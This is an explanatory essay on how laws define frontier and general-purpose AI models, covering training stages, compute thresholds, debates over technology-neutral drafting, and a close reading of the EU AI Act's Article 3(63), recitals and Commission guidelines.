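# Technology-Neutral and Architecture-Specific Drafting of Frontier AI Rules

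## How today's frontier models are made and why the law had to define them

Laws on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have to define which models they cover. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, all enacted, place duties on the developers of models that meet their definitions. A technology-neutral rule covers things by what they do or cause, whatever technique produces them, while the scope of an architecture-specific rule depends on how developers build or train an AI system. Some existing definitions mix the two. Legislators wrote them when developers made every leading model in much the same way, and included parts of that process in the legal text.

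"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable models of its time, "general-purpose AI model" is the EU's term, and "foundation model" comes from academic work. The three overlap so much that *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from Berkeley, uses one umbrella term for all of them. In a statute, however, each term has its own scope.

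### From raw text to a working agent

A current frontier model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number, called a weight or parameter, and training consists of adjusting these numbers. Most leading models use the same network design, the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the most relevant parts of its input. This description and much of what follows on the stages of production come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

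Pretraining comes first and has usually been the largest stage. Developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network. For text, the network predicts the next word, and the training program compares the prediction with the real next word and adjusts the weights slightly towards the right answer. This is called self-supervision, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes as learning from raw data by predicting missing information. The answers are already in the data, so nobody has to label them by hand, and a training set can therefore include a large part of the public internet. The run lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but little polish.

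Engineers measure the size of such a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. Sexton (2026) compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros, and the California and New York thresholds are ten times that.

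Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference alignment and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on selected examples of the behaviour they want. In preference alignment, they train it towards the outputs that people or other models judge to be better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

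In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the whole training sequence at small scale, using chess and language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then learned from worked-out lines of play. In the last stage they learned from their own attempts at puzzles, receiving a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

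Models also use computation after training, each time they answer a question. "Reasoning" systems generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and a longer chain uses more computation. Developers also surround the model with software, or "scaffolding", that gives it memory, a web browser or control of a computer. With this software, the model can plan, act, look at the result and act again, and people then call it an agent.

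### One model, several systems, many instances

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, illustrates four terms that legal texts do not always distinguish. The *model* is the trained network, which outside developers can call under the name gpt-6-astra. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, are AI *systems* because each combines one or more models with an interface, tools and safety filters. The same model can also be part of another company's system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, Cognition planned to build the model into its product Devin on launch day.

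Codex becomes an *agent* when a user gives it a goal, such as finding a fault in a large program, and it works through many steps, running code and reading the results. In Codex, Astra can keep notes after its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) has filled up, and can search earlier windows. An *agent instance* is one running copy. If two banks each set Codex to work on their own software, there are two instances with identical weights but different tasks, notes and permissions. An inspector could not tell from the weights what either instance can access.

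The choice between "model" and "system" therefore matters. In January 2025, Barrett and colleagues changed most mentions of "systems" to "models" in their guide because they were writing mainly for upstream developers. Sexton argues that legislation written for models will not cover agentic systems such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

### Why legislators wanted a separate class

Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) explain in *Defining "Frontier AI"* that Congress defines key terms in US federal law to set how far an agency's authority extends. The agency then writes regulations concrete enough for companies to know that the rules apply to them.

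Legislators needed a separate term for frontier models because the models' abilities are broad and hard to foresee. A law on hiring software can regulate hiring, but a general model has no single use to regulate, and its developer may not know everything it can do. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, performed passably on many tasks that nobody had explicitly trained it to do. Legislators worried in particular about help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. A list of permitted or forbidden uses is poorly suited to these dangers because they may appear only after training.

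The other attraction was that few companies could build such models. Rules aimed at those companies could leave users and small firms alone, and the companies could afford to comply.

In 2023 frontier models were also easy to find. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction error falls steadily as data and computation grow. These forecast average performance much better than any particular ability, but that was enough for legislators. Lawmakers used training computation as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they cared about. Developers could calculate it before starting a training run, and the chips and electricity were hard to hide. President Biden's 2023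 executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

The compute proxy becomes less selective each year. Sexton, citing estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by June 2025 and that 239 are projected to pass 10^26 by 2030.

### A definition that describes a training method

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021), a report from Stanford, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to "a wide range of downstream tasks". The last part of this definition describes what the model can be used for. The rest describes how the model is made, and it requires broad data but only "generally" self-supervision. That was reasonable in a research report describing the models of the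 day, but in a statute the same words become conditions, and a developer whose model fails one of them can argue that the law does not apply. Recent US texts keep the broad data set as a condition, while the EU definition depends on the model's generality.

The statutory definitions do not mention the transformer or any other network design, so a model's legal status would not change if a developer replaced the transformer with a different network and trained it on the same mass of text. A change of training method could change that status, even for an ordinary transformer, if the new method made the model broadly capable without the broad data set that a definition requires.

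AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, shows that the second kind of change is possible in principle. Its predecessor AlphaGo began by imitating human play, but AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. It could only play board games, so a test of generality would exclude it anyway. A general system made the same way would be harder for a drafter to deal with, and Shen and colleagues explain why nobody has a practical way to make one for language. An untrained network can write so many different things that it almost never produces a rewarded answer, which leaves reinforcement learning with next to nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore always start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model. For now, the broad-data condition still fits frontier language models.

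### Caputo's argument

A rule can stop serving its purpose well before its wording stops fitting. Caputo wrote *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) when companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs and some leading researchers were blaming a shortage of good text. Leading models already used about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), out of a world stock that one estimate put at around 300 trillion. His term "pretraining frontier" means the level of capability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone.

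If that level is a real ceiling, other companies would catch up with the leaders. Large developers would need fewer chips for pretraining, so chips would get cheaper and more newcomers would enter. Further progress would come from new ideas, which are harder to forecast than computing budgets. Regulators would have to watch many firms instead of a handful, and a threshold on training computation would no longer identify the models that matter.

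Caputo applied this to the EU Act. Formally, the threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate models by their capabilities. He expected the threshold to matter more in practice, because officials need some cutoff to decide which models to examine. The Act counts cumulative computation used for training, and he thought that wording would have to be read very broadly to cover what makes reasoning models strong.

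He did not claim any of this was certain. A breakthrough could revive pretraining, or progress could stall, and in either case existing rules would keep working. Regulators might also be able to track some new scarce input instead, such as chips for running models. He therefore made modest recommendations, calling for more transparency, a search for new bottlenecks, and regulators with enough expertise to follow a messier field.

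### What has happened since

Caputo was largely right about where progress comes from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a position paper, reports that GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, with less pretraining computation. Pretraining would have needed around 10^27 operations if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A rule that ranked the two models by pretraining computation alone would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 performs better.

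The gain is harder to divide between reinforcement learning and longer thinking. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumed was its base. He estimated what the reasoning model would score if it wrote no more than the base model did. He credited any advantage it kept at that length to reinforcement learning itself, and the rest of the gain to longer chains of thought.

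| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and the base model is a guess. Researchers at Epoch AI, working from the same data, had suggested an equal split. The two causes are also hard to separate, because reinforcement learning taught the model to use chains up to 30 times as long. An equal split would still be awkward for a law that counts training operations, because half of the improvement would depend on computation done after the count ends.

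Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. The speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Pretraining still matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best performance models reach after post-training still rises consistently with pretraining computation. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and claims that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied. The chess experiments support the first claim better than the second. Shen and colleagues found that longer pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. On hard puzzles,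 though, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent before. As the training budget grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning also rose, from 5% to 32% for their 20-million-parameter model. These models are tiny, and nobody outside the large companies can check whether the same trend holds at the frontier.

Pretraining may be growing again. OpenAI attributes Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. SemiAnalysis, a commercial analysis firm, says in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model and has since fixed its problems with pretraining. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took around 10^27 operations, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress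 in Two*. Neither company has confirmed these accounts.

The crowded field that Caputo described as a possibility has not appeared at the very top. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and its growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Caputo's scenario depended on advanced chips becoming plentiful once pretraining slowed, but demand for them still exceeds supply.

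## Deciding how technology-neutral a rule should be

Drafters of a frontier model definition must decide how much of the model's production process to write into it. Lawyers call this the question of technology neutrality, and were arguing about it long before today's AI models existed. *The Law of Unintended Consequences* (Reed, 2007) traces the phrase in EU legislative documents back to July 1998, when it appeared in a text on protecting minors from undesirable online content. The EU made technology neutrality a working principle of telecommunications law in 2002, when it adopted common rules for competing networks.

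### What people mean by neutrality

Reed (2007) points out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that advocates of neutrality use the word in several different senses. Three of these senses matter for a definition of frontier AI.

In one sense, a technology-neutral law regulates effects, not the means of producing them. For example, an emissions trading scheme rewards a factory for emitting less carbon and lets the owner choose how to do it.

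Neutrality can also mean equal treatment. The law should treat two technologies alike if they do the same job and pose the same danger, but it may treat them differently where they differ in a relevant way. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) gives the example of unsolicited messages, where stricter rules for faxes than for emails are arguably fair because the costs are different. By the same reasoning, a rule that singles out models trained with a lot of computation is unequal only if computation has no bearing on the danger.

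People also call a law neutral when it will still work after the technology has changed, which policymakers often call future-proofing. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that laws need to be future-proof because legislatures do not have time to revisit them every six months. They add a related aim, that the law should not steer innovation by "picking winners".

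A law can have one of these qualities without the others. It can treat all of today's techniques alike and still be useless in ten years, and a rule about one technique can last for decades if the technique stays in use.

### How general the wording can be

Bennett Moses uses an imaginary rule that every new car must have ABS brakes to show the difficulty. The rule favours one product, so a legislator might consider what the brakes are for and instead require that a car stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road. Every existing braking technology could then compete on equal terms. But if a company later invented a car with poor brakes that bounced harmlessly off anything it hit, the car would fail the test even though it protected people just as well. The legislator could keep making the goal more general, until the rule was that everyone must act so as to preserve human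 life. That rule would cover every possible invention, but a car maker could not work out from it what to build.

She advises drafters to write the rule in terms of the highest-level goal at which it still works in practice. She also warns against shorthand. A drafter who writes "document" may mean any preserved communication, and can define the term that way.

Definitions of frontier AI also vary in generality. "A model pretrained on broad data by self-supervision" is specific, like the rule about ABS brakes. "A model that competently performs a wide range of tasks" also covers other training methods, but someone has to judge what counts as competent and wide. "AI that could cause a catastrophe" applies however the AI is built, but a developer could not tell in advance whether it had to comply.

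Sometimes more general wording is not yet usable. When the US Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927, the only way to prevent interference was to keep stations off each other's frequencies. Engineers later found other ways, which made that narrow goal obsolete, but Bennett Moses doubts that Congress could have written a workable neutral rule in 1927. The computation thresholds of 2023 can be defended on similar grounds, because legislators had little else they could measure.

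### The case for neutral rules

The usual argument for technology-neutral rules is that they last longer. The EU's 2002 telecommunications directive essentially defined a network as a system for conveying signals by electromagnetic means, whatever information they carry. According to Meyers and colleagues, that definition has since covered many new technologies. Courts can also stretch general words to fit new things. Leenes, a Dutch professor of regulation, describes how the Supreme Court of the Netherlands applied a provision protecting people's assets to electricity. The judges reasoned that electricity has value and that people can control, transfer and accumulate it, so it deserved the same protection.

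Neutral wording also avoids favoring one technique over another. If a rule applied only to models trained on broad data, a developer who avoided it by training in another way would gain an unjustified advantage over competitors.

The argument about evasion is less clear-cut. A company can change its training method to escape a definition more easily than it can change what its product can do. But Meyers and colleagues note that legislators sometimes choose specific rules precisely to stop companies from gaming the law. A rule about effects stops companies from evading it by changing technique, but it gives their lawyers more room to argue that the effect is absent.

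### The case against

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, describes the central trade-off. Legislation should be abstract enough to last and concrete enough for people to know where they stand, but improving one usually weakens the other. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) explains why small companies suffer most from abstract rules. When a rule requires a certain result instead of a certain component, a company may have to guess which technology will achieve it. Some regulators therefore add examples of technologies that would comply.

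This worry matters less for the developers of frontier models, who can afford legal advice, than for the smaller companies that modify those models. Precision also has drawbacks. SCL's *How To Make Bad Law* (2010) attributes the poor quality of computer law largely to legislators' pursuit of technical exactness.

A more political objection is that a broad rule also applies to inventions that legislators had never seen or debated when they voted for it. The American legal scholar Paul Ohm has argued that lawmakers should often prefer technology-specific laws because these go out of date, and parliament then has to look at the subject again. The result in the Dutch electricity case seems sensible, but judges rather than legislators made the decision.

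Vague rules also give power to whoever fills in the details. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, much of that work goes to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies in which industry has a strong position. They have to turn general requirements, such as those on human oversight and data governance, into technical standards, which involves some political choices.

In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, Greenberg questions whether technology-neutral laws last. US copyright law has relied on technology-neutral default rules for about four decades. He argues that Congress has revised it repeatedly in that time, and that equivalent technologies have still been treated inconsistently. He proposes "technological discrimination", meaning that legislators write laws for known technologies, use neutral wording within that domain, and leave courts and agencies to decide whether an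 innovation falls under them. Copyright is only one field, and its many revisions could be due as much to pressure from rival industries as to neutral drafting. But his evidence counts against the assumption that general wording is enough to make a law durable.

Bennett Moses reaches a compatible conclusion with a different argument. She thinks that only a whole legal system, including the agencies and courts that apply and update the rules, can be neutral. In her car example, parliament would make an agency responsible for ensuring safe vehicle design, and the agency would write the rule on stopping distances and replace it when necessary. Even then, the agency could do nothing about a means of transport that was not a vehicle.

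### Assumptions that neutral wording can hide

A text can depend on a particular technology without naming it. Birnhack, in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, argues that drafters write with a particular technology in mind, and that this becomes visible only when a new one arrives. He recommends working back from a law's text to identify the technology its drafters assumed.

In *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, Reed examined four EU directives that had all worked badly when circumstances changed, even though he judged their wording largely neutral. He concluded that they failed to adapt because each contained an assumption about how people would organise their activities, which he calls an embedded business model.

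The Data Protection Directive of 1995 is his clearest example. It was based on laws from the 1970s, when an organisation typically had one computer, a few technical staff and central control over its files. The directive therefore placed its duties on a "controller", who decides why and how to process personal data. By 2007 almost every university lecturer was making such decisions on a personal computer. On a strict reading, each was a controller and had to notify the national authority. Universities and companies coped by filing descriptions too broad to be informative.

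The E-Money Directive had a different flaw, which was that it defined electronic money as value stored on an electronic device. Its drafters expected people to carry electronic coins on a chip card, but PayPal, which became the largest non-bank payment service, moved sums between accounts in its own books.

Building a model of how an activity works into a rule does no harm if the model is stable. Reed finds no major difficulty with the model in the UK's Partnership Act of 1890, because Parliament wrote the Act long after people had settled on how partnerships work. Legislators have usually written rules for information technology before people had settled on how to use it, and the same is true of frontier AI.

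### How the EU AI Act changed between 2021 and 2024

In its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission said that its definition of AI aimed to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". Yet the definition covered software developed with techniques listed in an annex: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical methods. Its neutrality therefore depended on how many techniques the annex listed and on the Commission's proposed power to amend the list.

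The Council, which represents the member states, and much of the AI industry wanted a narrower definition centred on machine learning because it would give more legal certainty. The European Parliament wanted a neutral definition that could apply to future systems. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the broad approach violated neutrality, since in its view only machine-learning systems that nobody could interpret raised new problems. The think tank was arguing for a technology-specific rule, but it appealed to neutrality just as supporters of the broad definition did.

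The final text has no annex of techniques. Its definition closely follows one agreed at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Meyers and colleagues consider this a good example of functional drafting, because the definition applies whether the system infers by logical rules, from labelled examples or by trial and error.

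By then the draft had run into a different problem. The Act sorted AI systems into levels of risk mainly by their intended purpose, with special duties for uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and migration. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had no single intended purpose. The list of techniques covered ChatGPT, since it was a product of machine learning, but the risk levels assumed that each product had a single intended purpose. Reed had found assumptions of this kind about products in the older directives.

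Companies also disagreed about who was responsible. Those that built products on somebody else's model said they could not take responsibility for its faults, while the model developers said the same about uses they did not choose.

Legislators responded with a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. All providers of these models have duties such as documenting them and respecting copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce risks and report serious incidents. The definition of a general-purpose model includes models trained with self-supervision but does not require self-supervision. The presumption of systemic risk, however, depends on the 10^25 threshold.

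France, Germany and Italy opposed the two levels of duties during the negotiations. They said the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the plan broke with its technology-neutral approach. DOT Europe, an industry association, and other signatories made much the same complaint. The final Act kept the chapter and entered into force in August 2024.

### Did the departure from neutrality help?

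There is a good argument that this departure made the Act more future-proof. Without the new chapter, the Act would have been out of date when it took effect, because it focused on particular uses and had no proper place for models that can serve almost any use. Telecommunications regulators could assume that the choice of network made little difference to public safety. Larger AI models, however, can have abilities that smaller ones lack and that their developers did not foresee, so a rule for a particular class of models may reflect a real difference in risk. On this view, a technology-specific provision helps a law last whenever it widens the law's coverage. Hildebrandt (2013) had already argued, in work on data protection, that technology-neutral law needs technology-specific law to compensate for its effects.

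Meyers and colleagues think parts of the Act will become outdated. They call the use of computation thresholds "a significant shift away from technological neutrality", and expect companies and officials to focus on the amount of computation instead of the risk. They also expect the thresholds to fail to cover dangerous models. In distillation, for example, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", which may inherit the teacher's risks while its own training stays below the threshold.

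Their second concern is the Act's division of roles into model providers, system providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system professionally). These roles suit a simple chain in which AI passes from one to the next, but companies combine several models in one product and train models on the outputs of others. Many also get models through hosting platforms such as Microsoft's catalogue, which had more than 1,700 models when the paper appeared. It is unclear whether the operator of such a platform counts as a provider, a distributor or neither. Agents, which choose their own steps, also fit the categories poorly.

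Fixed roles can also leave safety gaps. If the provider of a systemic-risk model learns of a serious incident at one customer, it must tell the authorities, but the Act does not specifically require it to warn other companies that use the model.

The paper proposes "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should not favour one way of dividing work between companies without a good reason, such as accountability. Under this proposal, the law could still give one company the main responsibility before release. After release, every company in the chain would have a duty to share the information that others need to deal with harm. The paper cites a precedent from telecommunications. The EU defined a telephone service partly by the conveyance of signals, and the paper reports that internet calling services fell outside the definition although many did the same job. Companies complained about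 the unequal rules until a later law removed the distinction.

The paper discloses support or input from Amazon, Microsoft, the technology company TCS and the Belgian telecommunications regulator IBPT, all members of CERRE, and says they are not responsible for its contents. Amazon and Microsoft have an interest in how the Act treats AI companies, so the paper's criticisms of the thresholds deserve some caution. But both companies also run hosting platforms, so a duty on everyone in the chain to share information would presumably apply to them too.

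These two assessments conflict less than they appear to. The favourable one is about coverage, because the new chapter brought in a class of models that the 2021 proposal would have handled badly. Meyers and colleagues ask whether the tests and roles in that chapter will still make sense as the industry changes. A law that gains coverage in 2024 can still become less accurate by 2027. Meyers and colleagues also accept that neutrality is not absolute and that a technical criterion is justified while it remains a reasonable proxy for risk. They credit the 10^25 threshold with getting implementation started, and expect it to matter less as the EU's AI Office learns to judge models more directly.

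Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating the general-purpose chapter as one decision. Legislators created a category for broadly capable models and also attached a training computation threshold to it. The Act was extended mainly by the category, which would still exist if the Commission changed the threshold or stopped using it. The weaknesses of training computation as a measure are therefore not a reason to reject the category.

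There is still disagreement over whether models needed their own category. Meyers and colleagues suggest that legislators could conceivably have left responsibility with system providers and classified each system by its use. That would have avoided one fixed role, but it would also have placed the duties on companies that knew little about how a model was trained and could do little to change it. Legislators had also already heard each side blame the other. For dangers that originate in the model, the case for a separate category is stronger.

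### Regulating only outcomes

The three governments' position points towards a simpler approach, which is to regulate what people do with models or the harm that results, instead of the models themselves. Legislators would then not need to define a frontier model or choose a proxy for danger. This approach suits many familiar harms. For example, if a company's hiring software discriminates, a court can award the applicant compensation and order the company to stop, whatever technique the software uses.

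The main reason for imposing duties during development is that liability rules take effect only after the harm. Compensation would be of little use after a biological attack or the loss of control over an AI system. The threat of liability also deters only developers who can foresee the danger, and the developer of a general model may not be able to.

However, a rule about outcomes can sometimes be applied before an accident happens. An inspector can apply the stopping-distance rule before a car is sold, because a test on a wet track predicts fairly well how the car will stop on a wet road. If tests of AI models predict dangerous behaviour equally well, a legislator can regulate results before release and ignore the training method. Otherwise, the law needs some other sign of danger that a developer can observe in time. Meyers and colleagues propose the number of users as a technology-neutral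 alternative to computation that is harder to game. It measures how many people are exposed, but a developer can only count users after release, and a model that a company uses only internally may have very few.

### Questions to answer before choosing

According to Koops, how technology-neutral a rule should be depends on its goal, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. These factors and the history of the AI Act suggest six questions to ask about a rule on frontier models.

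1. Does the way a model is made change the danger that the legislator has in mind? If the danger comes only from what the model can do, the training method belongs in the text at most as evidence of ability.
2. Must the duty apply before release? If so, the developer has to be able to check the criterion by then, which rules out counts of users and records of past harm.
3. What is the most general wording that a developer could apply to its own model without asking the regulator? Anything more general needs guidance or examples to go with it.
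4. What does the draft assume about the industry? It may take for granted that each product has one purpose, or that one company trains a model and another sells the product.
5. If a new kind of AI appears, would it be worse to regulate it without a debate or to miss it until parliament acts? Broad wording makes the first mistake more likely, and narrow wording the second.
6. Who will keep the details up to date? If an expert agency has the power and the staff, the statute can stay general. If nobody does, a concrete rule with an expiry date may be safer, because parliament will have to return to it.

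## Reading the EU definition of a general-purpose AI model

Whether a company has to follow the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models depends on the definition in Article 3(63). *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, lists it as one of 68 definitions. The definition is one long sentence that mentions a training method, self-supervision, without requiring it. Self-supervision and pretraining matter more in the recitals, where legislators explain the articles, and in the Commission's guidelines for applying them.

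### The sentence phrase by phrase

The definition begins with "an AI model". Article 3 defines "AI system" but not "AI model". Recital 97, which the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* quotes at length, adds only that a model is an essential part of a system and needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

The next phrase describes training: "including where such an AI model is trained with a large amount of data" through self-supervision "at scale".

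The model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Developers must also be able to build it into a variety of systems or applications.

The definition applies regardless of how a company supplies the model. Recital 97 mentions software libraries, downloads, physical copies and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software use a model that stays on its developer's computers. The definition ends with an exception for models in research and development.

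### Why self-supervision is only an example

The words "including where" make self-supervised training an example of how a general-purpose model may be trained, not a requirement. A model trained entirely by reinforcement learning would also qualify if it could competently perform a wide range of tasks. Deleting the whole clause on training would not change which models the definition covers.

The words "including where" are easy to leave out when quoting the definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), for example, starts its quotation after them, at "trained with". A reader who saw only that version would probably think a model must be trained using self-supervision to meet the definition.

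Recital 97 supports the broader reading. Under it, the definition should depend on a model's "key functional characteristics", in particular its generality and its ability to perform many tasks. The recital adds that developers typically train these models on a lot of data by "various methods", such as reinforcement learning, as well as self-supervised and unsupervised learning. It still mentions the large amount of data, but as a description of what is typical.

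Recital 98 is less neutral because it mentions a training method. It says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", "should be considered" general and competent at a wide range of tasks. Nobody needs to examine the abilities of a model with all these features to conclude that it is general. Other models may still be general, because the recital presents the number of parameters as only one way of determining generality. For a large model trained by reinforcement learning alone, somebody would have to examine what the model can do.

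The shortcut is also too broad if taken literally, because it does not specify the subject of the data. It would cover a billion-parameter model that was trained by self-supervision on weather records and can only forecast the weather. Such a model plainly fails the requirement in Article 3(63) to perform a wide range of tasks.

Recital 99 calls large generative models "a typical example" of a general-purpose AI model because they can flexibly generate text, audio, images or video, and it does not mention training.

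### The legal weight of an article, a recital and a guideline

Article 3(63) is binding law. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act, recitals have no binding force by themselves, though courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. A court could therefore cite recital 97 to confirm that self-supervision is an example, but it would find it much harder to use recital 98 to add a condition that the article lacks.

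The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter a great deal in practice, because the Commission alone enforces these rules and bases its enforcement on its own interpretation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that disagrees with the guidelines might have to go to court to find out whether its own reading is correct.

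### The Commission's test for a general-purpose model

Officials concluded that they could not list the abilities that make a model general, because such models have too many possible uses. They also wanted a test that a small company could apply without much work. The European Commission therefore adopted an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

- the developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train the model; and
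- the model can generate language, images from text or video from text.

Language includes speech and computer code. The Commission gave it priority because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The Commission included images and video because a model that generates them from text can produce many different things.

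The number comes from recital 98, which gives a figure for parameters but not for the "large amount of data". Training computation grows with both, so officials could replace two thresholds with one. For large language models that use all their parameters on every token, the guidelines give the usual estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six consists of about two operations per parameter to run a token through the network and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with one billion parameters, the threshold works out as follows:

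D ≈ 10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

That is about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 15 trillion that Caputo gave for leading models in 2025. A model with ten billion parameters reaches the threshold after 1.7 trillion tokens.

The Commission compared this figure with eight widely used models, which it does not name. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. It is below the threshold, although it would probably count as general under recital 98. Another has only 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital mentions, but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Estimates for the other six range from about 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

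The Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy" and excludes models that meet the criterion but turn out not to be general, while including general models that don't meet it. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

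### How the threshold rose tenfold

The AI Office's consultation draft of April 2025 proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for models that generate text or images. A one-billion-parameter model would have reached that threshold after training on only 1.7 trillion tokens. The draft used four reference models, whose estimated training compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

By July the Commission had decided that several of the smaller examples were unrepresentative, because academic groups or non-profits had trained them purely for research. It changed the list and raised the threshold. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, appears in both documents. It was above the threshold in April and below it in July.

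The change shows how loosely the threshold is connected to recital 98. Both documents list a language model with one billion parameters, but the one in the July list took more than 200 times as much computation as the one in the April list. Officials could have defended almost any threshold in that range by choosing different examples. Their choice of commercially typical models is sensible for a law about products on the market, but it means the right threshold will change whenever companies start training small models on more data.

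### The Commission's own examples

The guidelines give one example of a model inside the class and nine examples outside it. The table combines similar cases.

| What the developer trained the model to do | FLOP | Does it meet the criterion? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate text, after training on a broad range of language | 10^24 | Yes | Probably inside |
| Generate text, without competence at a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | Outside |
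| Transcribe speech, or turn text into speech | 10^24 | Yes | Outside |
| Increase the resolution of images, or fill in missing parts | 10^24 | Yes, according to the Commission | Outside |
| Generate music with lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | Outside |
| Generate sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | 10^24 | Yes | Outside |
| Play chess or video games | 10^24 | No | Outside |
| Model the weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | Outside |

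Six of the nine excluded models meet the criterion. The European Commission excludes them because each can do only a narrow set of tasks, so for these models the wording of Article 3(63) takes precedence over the numerical criterion.

The two image examples do not match the criterion, which requires a model to generate images from text. A model that increases the resolution of a photograph does not do that. The April draft covered any model that could generate images, so the reasoning may be left over from it. The mismatch does not change the result.

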